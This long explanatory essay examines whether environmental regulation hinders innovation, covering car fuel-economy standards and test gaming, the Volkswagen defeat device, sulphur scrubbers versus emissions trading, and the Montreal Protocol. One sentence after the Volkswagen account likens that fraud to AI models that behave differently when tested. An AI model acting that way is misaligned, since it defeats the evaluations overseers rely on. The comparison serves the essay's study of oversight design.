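Fuel economy tests, like those for tailpipe emissions, follow a fixed driving cycle in a laboratory, which gives companies a reason to improve the test result instead of the car. That incentive became much stronger in 2009, when the European Union (EU) replaced its voluntary targets with a mandatory one, backed by fines. New cars had to emit no more than 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on average by 2015, and the limit for 2020 was 95 grams. Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee, in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), documented a large increase in the gap between European cars' emissions in the laboratory and on the road. Although gaming the test does not reduce emissions on the road, they found that buyers could still benefit on balance, because it is cheaper than improving the car and companies pass on some of the saving.

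The fines depended entirely on the laboratory figure, so the rule also encouraged this form of gaming. It is harder to prevent through better rules than reclassification is, because regulators need a repeatable test to treat companies equally. But they can check the results against fuel use on the road.

American regulators had the opposite problem, because some devices, such as systems that switch the engine off at traffic lights, save fuel on the road but make no difference in the test. EPA gave companies extra credit for fitting such devices. NHTSA now says that these credits spread technologies whose real benefits are uncertain and which many drivers dislike. Whether or not NHTSA is right, crediting devices one by one made the performance standard somewhat more like a technology standard, because a company could earn the credit by fitting an approved device, however much fuel it saved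 a particular driver.

In September 2015 EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating on air pollution tests for many of its diesel cars. The cars' software detected official test conditions and ran the pollution controls properly only then. According to EPA, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. American law bans such features, which it calls defeat devices. Gessner (2025) reports in *Shifting Gears* that the malpractice affected approval tests in the United States and Europe and was common among carmakers.

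The defeat device evaded the limits on nitrogen oxides, not those on fuel economy or carbon dioxide. But most European carmakers relied on diesel cars to meet the carbon dioxide standard, because diesels emitted less carbon dioxide per kilometre than petrol cars, and this left them with many diesels whose nitrogen oxides they had to control. The rules prohibited the fraud, but a predictable test made it possible, and regulators who relied on the laboratory took years to notice. The same weakness matters for AI models that behave differently under test.

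### What companies did with better engines

Engines improved during the same decades. Christopher Knittel estimated in *Automobiles on Steroids* (2011) that American fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60 percent between 1980 and 2006 if cars had kept their 1980 weight and power. Carmakers used most of the gain to make vehicles heavier and more powerful, so actual fuel economy rose much less.

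This is poor evidence for the ossification claim, since engineers clearly kept improving engines, but it isn't good evidence for the standards either. The standard for cars stayed at 27.5 mpg from 1990 to 2010. In Rozendaal and Vollebergh's data, which start in 2000, the average company in the American market was already meeting it until new targets arrived around 2010. When most companies already meet a standard, they can use better technology for whatever buyers want, and with cheap petrol many buyers wanted power.

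In *The Effect of Vehicle Fuel Economy Standards on Technology Adoption* (2016), Thomas Klier and Joshua Linn examined how car companies respond when standards tighten. A company can save fuel by giving up something else, such as horsepower, or by adding technology that avoids that sacrifice. Klier and Linn estimated the best combinations of fuel economy, weight and power available at a given time, then checked whether companies had merely moved from one combination to another. Such trade-offs could not explain all the changes they saw in either the United States or Europe, so they concluded that tighter standards had also led companies to adopt fuel-saving technology.

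### Did the standards lead to new inventions?

Adoption could have meant only fitting devices that engineers had already developed. Rozendaal and Vollebergh tested for invention by counting car patents from 2000 to 2016. They included only inventions with patent applications in all of Europe, the United States and Japan, which is expensive and so filters out trivial ideas. This left 34,622 inventions from 3,646 patent holders, most of which were parts suppliers and research firms. They classed patents for electric, hydrogen and hybrid vehicles as "clean" and those for the combustion engine as "dirty", including a "grey" group that made the engine more efficient.

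The main novelty was how they measured stringency:

stringency = (current average emissions − target) ÷ years left until the target applies

They set stringency to zero if the target was voluntary or if the average carmaker already met it. If new cars emit 160 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre and a mandatory target of 130 grams applies in five years, stringency is 30 ÷ 5, or 6 grams a year. If carmakers make no progress for three years, it rises to 15 grams a year, because they have only two years left to make the same cut. The EU's first mandatory target was less strict. When the EU announced it in 2009, new cars averaged 145.7 grams and carmakers had six years to reach 130, or 2.62 grams a year.

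A parts supplier may sell in several markets, so Rozendaal and Vollebergh gave each firm a weighted mix of European, American and Japanese stringency, with weights based on where the firm had filed patents before 2000. They compared each firm's patents with its stringency in the previous year, controlling for fuel taxes, fuel prices, research subsidies and the firm's existing stock of knowledge.

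An increase in stringency of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the sample, went with 11 percent more clean patents. For a firm exposed to only one market, the estimate implies that raising stringency from the EU's 2.62 grams a year to 6 grams would bring about 13 percent more clean patents. Electric and hydrogen vehicles account for most of the effect. The estimate for hybrids was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the one for more efficient combustion engines was significant only at the loosest conventional level. There was no sign that standards reduced patenting on combustion engines. Without any standards, there would have been an estimated 2,041 fewer clean patents from 2001 to 2016, or about one in eight.

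Two studies from 2010, one by Joseph Crabb and Daniel Johnson and the other by Vollebergh, had found no effect of fuel economy standards on green patents. Rozendaal and Vollebergh give two reasons. In most of the years those studies covered, the average company already met the standards, so they put little pressure on companies to innovate. The studies also measured stringency by the level of the standard, which doesn't reflect how far companies were from meeting it or how long they had. For example, a standard of 27.5 mpg is demanding if cars average 20 mpg but irrelevant if they average 30. The same problem might affect other research that finds no link between regulation and innovation, because measuring stringency badly tends to make its effect look smaller.

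There are still reasons for caution about the new result. Regulators may have tightened standards, and companies may have filed patents, because both expected electric cars to improve. Rozendaal and Vollebergh think this is unlikely, since electric cars were rare and very expensive when the main targets arrived, and only two manufacturers had met the EU's voluntary targets for 2008. They also argue that lobbying and gaming would make their estimate too low, because companies use both as substitutes for research. Nearly half of the patent holders had no patents before 2000, which is a harder weakness to address. They gave these firms the average weights, so the data show no difference between them in how exposed they were to each market.

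The study's biggest limitation as evidence on technology forcing is that companies could have met every standard in it with combustion engines alone. Rozendaal and Vollebergh cite this in defense of their result, since it suggests that regulators were not simply predicting a switch to electric cars. But it also means that the standards did not force the technology they seem to have encouraged. About half of the extra patents came from Japanese standards, which were based on the best product already on the market. The study is good evidence that a binding performance standard can push companies to look beyond existing techniques, which contradicts the broad form of the ossification claim. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a regulator demands something that nobody can yet do.

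### Suppliers after the diesel scandal

The Volkswagen scandal gave economists an unusual way to test the same idea. Among the carmakers that Gessner studied, diesel cars fell from more than half of the European market in 2014 to 34 percent in 2019. A company that had relied on diesels to keep its average carbon dioxide emissions down was suddenly further from the 95-gram target for 2020, even though the target had not changed. This put its suppliers' customer under more regulatory pressure, for reasons that had little to do with the suppliers' own research plans.

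Gessner measured pressure as the ratio of a carmaker's average emissions to the 2020 target. A carmaker at 114 grams, for example, would be 20 percent above the target. When the pressure on a supplier's customers rose by one percentage point because of the fall in diesel sales, the supplier applied for 11.2 percent more clean patents the following year, or 1.34 extra patents for the average supplier. Carmakers under more pressure were also more likely to start buying from suppliers that had patents on low-emission vehicles or cleaner engines. Gessner found no clear change in patents for combustion engines.

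The method works only if suppliers to diesel-heavy carmakers were not about to increase their clean research anyway. Gessner checked for earlier differences in patenting and for direct financial damage from the scandal, and neither explained the result. But the effect came from suppliers that already had some expertise. When Gessner compared five-year periods and controlled for the clean share of each supplier's earlier patents, the estimate stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant. So the study suggests that tougher standards make knowledgeable suppliers work harder, but it gives less reason to think the standards turn other firms into innovators.

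An average fuel economy standard affects suppliers much as the 1970 tailpipe limits did, by making carmakers willing to pay for technology they previously had little use for.

### American standards in 2026

By 2024 the United States had adopted much tougher standards. Under the Biden administration's rules, new cars and light trucks would have averaged about 50.4 mpg in the 2031 model year. In July 2025 Congress passed a budget law that left the standards in place but cut the penalty for missing any CAFE standard to zero.

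NHTSA replaced the fuel economy standards on 28 September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026), the agency expects an average of about 34.9 mpg in 2031 under the new rule. The final rule, NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), changes the standards from the 2022 model year onwards, but it will mainly affect cars from 2028 onwards because companies have already built most of the earlier ones.

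It is unclear whether 34.9 mpg improves on what companies already sell. Roll Call gives an average of 30.1 mpg for 2024, which would make 34.9 a modest improvement. The Center for Biological Diversity claims in *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026) that the rule allows a 2031 fleet less efficient than the 2024 one. The center is a party to a lawsuit against the rule, but its claim could still be right, because fuel economy figures differ a good deal depending on whether laboratory results are adjusted for real driving and how electric cars are counted.

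The government expects the change to cut the average price of a new vehicle by $1,300. NHTSA also estimates that drivers will spend about $1,600 more on fuel over the vehicle's life, so on these figures the average buyer does not save money overall, at least before discounting future fuel costs.

Opponents sued within days. A coalition of 26 states, counties and cities challenged the rule on 2 October, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files lawsuit challenging Trump Administration’s illegal rollback* (2026). Five environmental and consumer groups sued the same day, according to St. John's *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over eased vehicle fuel economy rules* (2026). The rule was to take effect 60 days after publication, on 30 November 2026 according to PolicyRisk's *Government Wants Your Opinion on SAFE Vehicle Rule III* (2026),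 a digest of federal rules.

### Was the old standard an electric car mandate?

The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, called the old standards an illegal mandate to build electric cars. As St. John points out, no federal rule required companies to sell them or anyone to buy them. But if petrol cars and trucks averaged 35 mpg and electric cars counted as using no fuel, about 31 percent of sales would have to be electric for the whole fleet to reach the 50.4 mpg target. The actual formula gives electric cars a high but finite mpg figure, so the true share would be somewhat higher. Companies could have sold fewer electric cars by selling more hybrids, so the standard left some choice of method. The main carmakers' association nevertheless said that it effectively required a switch to electric vehicles.

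The legal argument matters more for the ossification debate. The CAFE law bars NHTSA from considering electric cars when it decides what level of fuel economy is feasible. The agency now says that its 2020, 2022 and 2024 rules broke this restriction by including electric cars in the calculation. On this reading, it cannot set a standard beyond what petrol and diesel vehicles can achieve, however cheap electric cars become. If the courts agree, the statute will have tied the stringency of the standard to an old technology, which is a form of ossification. Companies could still sell electric cars and count them towards their averages.

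To undo the light-truck problem, the agency also proposed moving many crossovers and similar vehicles back into the car class from the 2028 model year, and the final rule changes the classification. The move lowers both the car and truck averages, the reverse of the worked example, because the reclassified vehicles are less efficient than most cars but more efficient than most trucks. NHTSA proposed lower targets to allow for this. In *Comments on NHTSA SAFE III NPRM* (2026), the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, supported revising the standards but called extra time for the new classification "an acute need", since companies had planned their models around the old one.

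### What reversals do to investment

NHTSA issued four final rules on these standards between 2020 and 2026, and a company may need most of that time to develop a new engine or vehicle. A target affects research only if companies expect it to last. In Rozendaal and Vollebergh's terms, a company that sees an even chance of repeal might treat a required cut of 6 grams a year as if it were 3. It may well do even less, because it can usually start late if the target lasts but can't recover the cost of a battery factory if the target is repealed.

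Reversals also disadvantage companies that worked to comply with the rule, as the D.C. Circuit feared would happen to Ford in 1973. NHTSA expects some companies to beat the new standards easily in 2027, partly because they had already paid for technology to meet the old ones. Competitors that fell behind no longer owe a penalty. Companies that earned credits by beating the standard also lose out, because others have little reason to buy credits to avoid a penalty of zero. Shares in Tesla, which sells only electric cars, fell after the announcement.

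The economist Sue Helper told NPR in *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026) that weakening the standards would slow progress and make American carmakers less competitive, because they would get less practice at building the cars that other countries want. A later administration could tighten the rules again. That possibility gives companies some reason to continue their research, but also makes it harder for them to know what to build.

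The damage to innovation may be smaller than the change from 50.4 to 34.9 suggests. Carmakers and their suppliers sell worldwide, and Rozendaal and Vollebergh attribute only about a quarter of the extra clean patents to American standards. American petrol also cost close to $4.50 a gallon in September 2026, which gives buyers their own reason to want efficient cars. Rozendaal and Vollebergh's data end in 2016, before the first of these rules, so they can't show how much the reversals matter. But the patents suggest that companies respond to the annual cut they expect to have to make. If so, they should respond less to American targets after watching the government abandon one.

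## Did mandated scrubbers hold back sulphur control, and did emissions trading do better?

The United States has regulated sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants in three different ways. A 1971 rule limited what a new plant could emit and let its owner choose the method. A 1979 rule in effect made every new coal plant install a scrubber, a device that cleans the exhaust gas. A 1990 law gave plants tradable permits. Because the pollutant and the industry stayed the same, comparing these approaches is the closest thing to a direct test of ossification in the record of pollution regulation. Coal prices and scrubber technology also changed, however, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment.

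### How a scrubber works

Coal contains sulphur, which burns to form sulphur dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. A power plant can burn coal with less sulphur, wash some of the sulphur out of the coal before burning it, or remove the gas afterwards with a scrubber. In the 1960s many plants instead built taller chimneys, which spread the gas over a wider area.

A wet scrubber sprays the exhaust with a slurry of water and lime or ground limestone. The sulphur dioxide reacts with the slurry to form calcium compounds, which the plant collects as sludge. A dry scrubber uses much less water. The spray dries in the hot exhaust, and a fabric filter catches the powder. The exhaust stays hot enough that the plant doesn't have to reheat it.

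*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) reports that by then wet limestone scrubbers could reliably remove at least 95 percent of sulphur dioxide, and the leading dry type 80 to 90 percent. Commercial methods of cleaning coal before burning removed less than 30 percent of its sulphur. Wet scrubbers cost considerably more than dry ones but made up about 87 percent of the world's scrubber capacity.

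London power stations used scrubbers as early as 1926, but in 1971 only three commercial units were running at American power plants.

### From a limit to a percentage

The 1971 rule allowed new plants to emit up to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu of heat in the coal they burned. EPA had to base the limit on adequately demonstrated technology, and utilities sued, arguing that scrubbers did not qualify. But a plant with access to low-sulphur coal could comply without a scrubber, so the rule created a need for scrubbers mainly where such coal was hard to get, as it often was in the early 1970s.

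In 1977 Congress told EPA to require a percentage cut as well, measured against what the untreated coal would have emitted. The resulting 1979 rule kept the 1.2-pound ceiling and added a sliding scale. If U stands for untreated emissions in pounds per million Btu, the two rules were:

1971: emissions ≤ 1.2

1979: emissions ≤ 1.2 and ≤ 0.10 × U, or emissions < 0.60 and ≤ 0.30 × U

A new plant therefore had to remove 90 percent, unless it could get below 0.60 pounds by removing between 70 and 90 percent. The table shows the required removal for three kinds of coal, rounding at the 0.60 boundary.

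| Untreated emissions | Removal needed, 1971 | Emissions, 1971 | Removal needed, 1979 | Emissions, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | none | 1.0 | 70% | 0.30 |
| 4.0 | 70% | 1.2 | 85% | 0.60 |
| 8.0 | 85% | 1.2 | 90% | 0.80 |

Coal that emitted 1.0 pound already met the 1971 limit, but a new plant burning it after 1979 still had to remove 70 percent of the sulphur. Washing the coal could count towards the cut but couldn't achieve it alone, so the plant needed a scrubber. Nobody disputed this in the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), where both environmental groups and utilities challenged the rule. As the last row shows, a plant could lawfully emit 0.80 pounds from very dirty coal, while one that emitted 0.7 pounds from very clean coal without a scrubber would break the law.

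This was formally a performance standard, because it set a percentage and named no device, but in practice it was a technology standard that let owners choose only the type of scrubber.

### Why Congress wanted scrubbers

In the best-known political account, the 1981 book *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*, Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described an alliance between environmentalists and the producers of high-sulphur coal, most of it from the East and Midwest. Those producers would lose customers if new plants could comply by burning low-sulphur coal from the West. Requiring a scrubber at every new plant gave owners much less reason to pay for western coal. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) also describes the requirement as a way to protect miners' jobs in states with high-sulphur coal.

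The official reasons were more respectable. The parties in *Sierra Club v. Costle* agreed that Congress wanted new plants to burn high-sulphur coal, to leave the cleaner coal for old plants, where emissions were harder to control. They also agreed that Congress wanted strict standards to force the development of better technology. These aims are compatible with protecting miners, and Congress probably had all three in mind.

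EPA worried about locking in one design. The Sierra Club wanted at least 90 percent removal from every kind of coal, which wet scrubbers could achieve. Dry scrubbers were newer, and EPA thought a uniform 90 percent requirement would discourage companies from developing them for much of the country's low-sulphur coal. It chose a 70 percent minimum partly to allow for dry scrubbers, and estimated that developing them fully could save more than $1 billion a year compared with a uniform rule. The D.C. Circuit upheld the standard and ruled that EPA could consider how a limit would affect emerging technology.

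### Grandfathering and the old plants

The federal standards applied only to new and substantially modified plants. Congress exempted existing plants because fitting controls to them would cost more, and left them to state plans, which were usually less strict. A court opinion published by Environmental Law Reporter (1978) noted that this gave operators an incentive to avoid the rules for new plants.

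The simplest way to avoid them was to keep an old plant running. An old plant with no controls would emit 4.0 pounds per million Btu from the coal in the middle row of the table, nearly seven times as much as a new plant burning the same coal. A stricter rule for new plants could therefore make the air dirtier for a time, which was a large part of Ackerman and Hassler's complaint. EPA accepted this logic and argued that a uniform 90 percent rule might delay the retirement of older, dirtier plants.

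When EPA wrote the 1979 rule, it expected utilities to build about 350 new plants by 1995. Demand for scrubbers fell well short of expectations. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to utilities relying on existing plants, though slower growth in electricity demand probably contributed. Either way, the exemption for existing plants kept old techniques in use at the plants that caused most of the pollution.

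### Patents and operating experience

Taylor and colleagues tried to measure how each government action affected invention. They asked the patent examiner responsible for sulphur control which categories to search, and found 2,681 relevant American patents from 1887 to 1997. Before 1970 inventors filed no more than about four a year. After Congress authorised national standards in 1970, they never filed fewer than 76 a year. The number of companies selling scrubbers in the United States rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

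The government had begun funding research in the 1950s, but that funding alone had produced very few patents. In a regression on the full set of patents, public research spending explained 4 percent of the variation from year to year, while regulatory events explained 39 percent. In a smaller, more carefully selected set, regulatory events explained 64 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of regulation. Taylor and colleagues marked the periods when they thought inventors were likely to be responding to each event, which makes a good fit easier to find. They also counted as an event a failed attempt to pass an acid rain law in 1987, the year before patenting peaked, because the experts they interviewed said that inventors had expected it to pass.

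Public research may have been useful despite the weak correlation, because a few large projects can matter a great deal without producing many patents. In 1972 EPA paid for three prototype scrubbers at the Shawnee power plant, and Taylor and colleagues call these prototypes key to the design now used worldwide. EPA increased its research spending in the mid-1970s partly because utilities were resisting scrubbers and might win in court, so research and regulation were not really separate.

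Much of the improvement came after installation. Minerals clogged early scrubbers so badly that crews sometimes had to shut them down after a few days and clear them with jackhammers or dynamite. Utilities gradually learned the chemistry and hired or trained specialists. Taylor and colleagues studied 88 plants that had used wet limestone scrubbers for at least twelve years. Operating costs fell 17 percent each time the total electricity generated with such scrubbers doubled. At that rate, three doublings would reduce a $100 cost to about $57.

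The cost of building a standard wet scrubber halved over about twenty years. By 1989 the best wet scrubbers removed 95 percent of the sulphur dioxide and rarely broke down. Most of this progress came before emissions trading, which makes it hard to argue that requiring a device stops people from improving it.

The 1979 rule also changed which methods inventors worked on. Patents for cleaning coal before burning had grown quickly in the early 1970s, when cleaner coal could satisfy the rule then in force. They fell sharply after 1979, even though public research on coal cleaning continued. Work on dry scrubbers grew in the 1980s, helped by the 70 percent option and by the expectation that Congress would soon require cheap, moderately effective controls at old plants.

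### The trading programme

Congress instead passed a trading programme in 1990. The programme gave power plants a limited number of allowances, each permitting one ton of sulphur dioxide emissions. Under the U.S. Code, each generating unit had to hold enough allowances to cover its emissions for the year. Owners could sell spare allowances or save them for later.

The first phase began in 1995 and covered about 260 of the dirtiest units, which received allowances at a rate of 2.5 pounds per million Btu. A unit that burned 40 trillion Btu of coal a year would receive 2.5 × 40 million ÷ 2,000, or 50,000 allowances. If its owner switched to coal that emitted 1.0 pound per million Btu, the unit would emit 20,000 tons, and the owner could sell the other 30,000 allowances to the owner of a unit where cuts were more expensive. In 2000 the programme expanded to more than 2,000 units, with a national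 cap of 8.95 million tons, about half of emissions in 1980.

Besides creating a market, the programme brought in the old plants that the earlier rules had exempted and let them comply by switching to lower-sulphur coal.

Compliance cost much less than expected. Early forecasts put the price of an allowance at $250 to $350 in the first phase, but the price soon fell towards $100 and sometimes below. Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, call the programme a great success by almost all measures.

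Trading was only part of the reason the cost was low. Railway deregulation had made it much cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from the West, which Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, describe as a substantial and unplanned source of the programme's cost-effectiveness. Popp cites one estimate that switching fuels accounted for 55 percent of the cuts in 1995 and scrubbers for the rest. He also cites an estimate that better technology accounted for only $50, or about a fifth, of the change in the cost of cutting another ton between 1985 and 1995.

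A simple emission limit for old plants would also have let them switch to lower-sulphur coal. So part of the saving came from letting owners choose their method, which the 1971 rule had already done, and the rest came from trading.

### Did trading produce better scrubbers?

Economists had generally expected permits to spur more innovation than conventional rules, but patents for sulphur control were more common before 1990 than after. In a 2003 study, Popp examined whether the later patents at least did more to clean the air.

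Popp first built a measure of accumulated knowledge from past patents. A patent granted s years earlier counted as:

weight = e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s + 1)))

The 0.1 reduces a patent's weight as it goes out of date, and the 0.25 allows time for engineers to start using it. The weight is 0.22 in the year the patent is granted, peaks at 0.48 after four years and falls to 0.13 after twenty. Popp then compared this measure with the performance of 180 scrubbers installed between the early 1970s and 1997, controlling for the rules each plant faced and the price of low-sulphur coal.

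Patents granted before 1990 had no detectable effect on how much sulphur dioxide new scrubbers removed. Each patent granted from 1990 onwards raised removal by about 0.024 percentage points after four years, or about 1.6 points at 66 patents a year. The older patents did reduce operating costs, which averaged about $3 million a year. Each one saved about $4,077 a year on a scrubber installed four years later. At the roughly 71 patents a year of the 1980s, one year's inventions would reduce those costs by nearly a tenth.

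The scrubbers that utilities bought fit this account. Of the 41 in Popp's sample that were subject to the 1979 rule, 18 removed exactly 90 percent of the sulphur and only seven removed more. Of the 26 installed from 1990 onwards that were not subject to the older federal standards, 19 removed at least 95 percent. Under the 1979 rule, a plant gained nothing by removing more than 90 percent, but under trading each extra ton it removed was worth the price of an allowance.

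This is good evidence that the percentage rule discouraged utilities from buying better scrubbers, but weaker evidence that trading led anyone to invent them. Scrubbers that removed 95 percent existed by 1989, so some buyers in the 1990s were choosing a technology that conventional regulation had already produced. Popp dates patents by when the government granted them, typically about two years after the application, so many of those granted in 1990 and 1991 must have come from research done before Congress created the market. The programme also directly subsidised high removal by giving extra allowances to plants that installed equipment removing at least 90 percent.

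Popp checked whether the older inventions had merely been slow to spread. Even if patents took 17 years to have their greatest effect, those from the 1970s made almost no difference to sulphur removal. This only partly solves the problem, because the sample includes so few scrubbers from the 1990s.

### Patenting after trading began

Margaret Taylor's *Innovation Under Cap-and-Trade Programs* (2012) examined the sulphur programme and a similar one for nitrogen oxides in the Northeast. According to Berkeley Lab, where Taylor works, patenting peaked before each programme became law and fell to its lowest level since 1970 once trading began. Analysts had overestimated how hard the targets would be to meet. Allowances turned out to be cheap and owners had saved up many of them, so companies cancelled investments in cleaner technology and inventors could expect smaller returns from their research.

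Emissions trading hurt the prospects of dry scrubbers most. Companies had developed them in the 1980s for old plants that might each have to make a moderate cut in emissions. Under trading, a utility could do better by switching many of its plants to cleaner coal and fitting a few with highly effective wet scrubbers. Taylor's 2018 slides, *On Innovation Decision Science*, also note that some utilities just ran their existing scrubbers more. In the earlier study, Taylor and colleagues conclude that the 1990 law ended the expectation of a large market for dry scrubbers and produced a smaller market for wet ones than the industry had hoped.

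The cap was probably too loose to encourage much invention. Grist's *Does cap-and-trade produce technological innovation* argues that a stricter cap would have raised prices and encouraged more of it, and Legal Planet's *Pollution Markets Haven't Stimulated Innovation* (2012) also warns against setting caps too high. But the cap did not tighten automatically when compliance proved cheap, and Berkeley Lab reports that the targets stayed the same even as scientific evidence for stricter ones grew.

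Earlier trading programmes mostly spread methods that companies could already buy. In *Adopt or Innovate* (2018), Calel attributes this more to the state of the technologies than to trading itself. Wet scrubbers were mature by 1990, so patenting might have declined under any policy. Patent counts would also leave out some useful changes, such as learning to burn western coal in a boiler designed for eastern coal.

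### Evidence for and against ossification

| | 1971 emission limit | 1979 percentage rule | 1990 trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet scrubbers | Patents and suppliers multiplied | Cheaper and more reliable, but few utilities bought more than 90% removal | Fewer patents and sales than expected, but higher removal |
| Dry scrubbers | Still experimental | Developed for low-sulphur coal | Lost their expected market |
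| Cleaning coal before burning | Patents grew quickly | Patents collapsed | Patents did not recover |
| Switching to cleaner coal | Enough by itself | Not enough at new plants | The largest source of cuts |

The 1979 rule favoured cheaper scrubbers and gave dry ones a chance to develop. Trading favoured the spread of the cheapest known methods, along with very effective scrubbers at utilities that still wanted them. The 1971 limit, together with the state plans and the expectation of further rules, did the most to create an industry where almost none had existed.

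Critics of binding rules can fairly cite coal cleaning. Companies largely abandoned research on it after the rule made it insufficient, and nobody can know how much it would have improved. But it removed less than 30 percent of the sulphur at the time, so a strict enough emission limit would have excluded it too. Low-sulphur coal is a better example of waste, because the rule denied new plants full credit for using this cheap, effective method. Since the method was already well known, though, the rule mostly wasted money rather than holding back invention.

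The 90 percent figure is the critics' best evidence. Popp notes that the law called for a review of the standards every four years, and by 1989 the best scrubbers removed more than 90 percent. Yet eCFR's *Standards for sulfur dioxide (SO2)*, the current federal text, still lists 90 percent removal as one way to comply for plants begun as late as February 2005. This is closer to procedural ossification, since the required level did not change while the technology improved.

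Patenting, however, fell when utilities gained more freedom in 1990, whereas it should have risen if the scrubber requirement had been holding back a wave of invention. Cheap coal and mature technology weaken this test, but invention clearly didn't stagnate under prescriptive regulation. The requirement narrowed the search for better methods to scrubbers, where it produced a good deal of progress.

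EPA eventually proposed replacing the percentage requirement with a limit on emissions per unit of electricity, but the rules let owners choose either. Plants begun between March 2005 and early May 2011 must either emit no more than 1.4 pounds per megawatt-hour or remove 95 percent. Plants begun since then must either meet a limit of 1.0 pound per megawatt-hour, or a similar limit based on the electricity left after the plant's own use, or remove 97 percent. For a typical plant, 1.0 pound per megawatt-hour is about 0.1 pounds per million Btu, so coal that emits 1.0 pound per million Btu untreated would still need a cut of about 90 percent. Owners can again choose their method, but almost any new coal plant would need a scrubber.

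## How did the ozone treaties lead industry to replace CFCs?

The 1979 scrubber rule kept requiring 90 percent removal even after the best scrubbers could remove more. By contrast, members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, tightened its initial 50 percent cut in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to a ban within five years. Scholars still disagree about whether the treaty forced companies to find substitutes or formalized a change they were ready to make.

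### What CFCs did

CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Companies first sold them around 1930 as a safe replacement for toxic or flammable refrigerants. CFCs were cheap and stable, and manufacturers soon used them in spray cans, foams, air conditioners and solvents for cleaning electronics.

The same stability lets CFCs drift up unchanged to the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Sunlight there breaks chlorine atoms off the molecule, and each atom can start a cycle:

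Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this danger in 1974. A thinner ozone layer would cause more skin cancer and cataracts, and would probably reduce yields from farms and fisheries.

### The aerosol bans and the shelved research

The United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries banned CFCs in most spray cans in the late 1970s. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, describes these bans as practically free, because companies could sell pump sprays and roll-on deodorants instead. Patents on chemical substitutes for CFCs stayed rare. Similarly, in California in 1964, carmakers met a mild emissions limit by adjusting their engines instead of adopting the catalytic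 converter.

In 1975 DuPont, an American company and the world's largest producer of CFCs, promised to stop making them if good evidence showed that they endangered health. Some producers began research on substitutes for refrigeration and other uses in the late 1970s but gave it up around 1981, according to Edward Parson's 2003 history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, which Dugoua cites. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and regulation no longer seemed likely, as it had when they began. Industry had blocked a freeze on the remaining uses that EPA proposed in 1980, and the Reagan administration then came to office opposed to new regulation.

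### From a 50 percent cut to a ban

In 1985 scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. The following year DuPont publicly supported an international limit on CFCs and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later said the outcome was uncertain until the last minute. President Reagan unexpectedly overruled opponents in his administration, and Britain, the most prominent European opponent of controls, gave up the presidency of the European Community during the talks.

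The first targets were modest. Richer countries had to freeze their use of the five main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and by 50 percent from 1998. They could achieve much of this by recycling CFCs and wasting less. Some substitutes also existed. Producers already made one, HCFC-22, on a large scale, and American regulators approved it for fast-food packaging foam in 1988. But nobody had a full set of replacements for the growing refrigeration and air conditioning markets.

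DuPont at first refused to go further than the treaty. In early March 1988 three senators asked the company to keep its 1975 promise, but its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month an international panel of scientists attributed the loss of ozone to CFCs, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

Treaty members tightened the schedule in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992. The table shows how far richer countries had to cut the main CFCs below 1986 levels.

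| Year | Schedule agreed in 1987 | Agreed in 1990 | Agreed in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| 1996 | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 1999 | 50% | 85% | 100% |
| 2000 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The original schedule was only mildly technology-forcing. The ban was much more so, because companies could no longer rely on saving and recycling CFCs and had to replace them in almost every use.

### How the treaty could change

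The Protocol limits what each country produces and consumes, and it defines consumption in a way that officials can calculate from company and customs records:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol weights each chemical by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-11 therefore has a weight of 1, and CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8, so a country that used 1,000 tonnes of each started from a weighted total of 1,800. To halve that total, it could use any mix that came to 900, for example by giving up CFC-113 and keeping 900 tonnes of CFC-11. Governments did not need to measure leaks from millions of refrigerators, and companies could choose what to use instead.

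IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) explains that members can change the controls in two ways. An adjustment changes the schedule for chemicals already in the treaty and takes effect automatically. An amendment, which can add new chemicals, takes effect only after a set number of countries ratify it. If members can't agree on an adjustment, they can vote on it, so no single country can block it. They used adjustments to speed up the CFC cuts in 1990 and 1992, and in 2007 to move up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the first generation of substitutes, by about ten years. An AI safety standard that has to keep up with its field would need a similar procedure.

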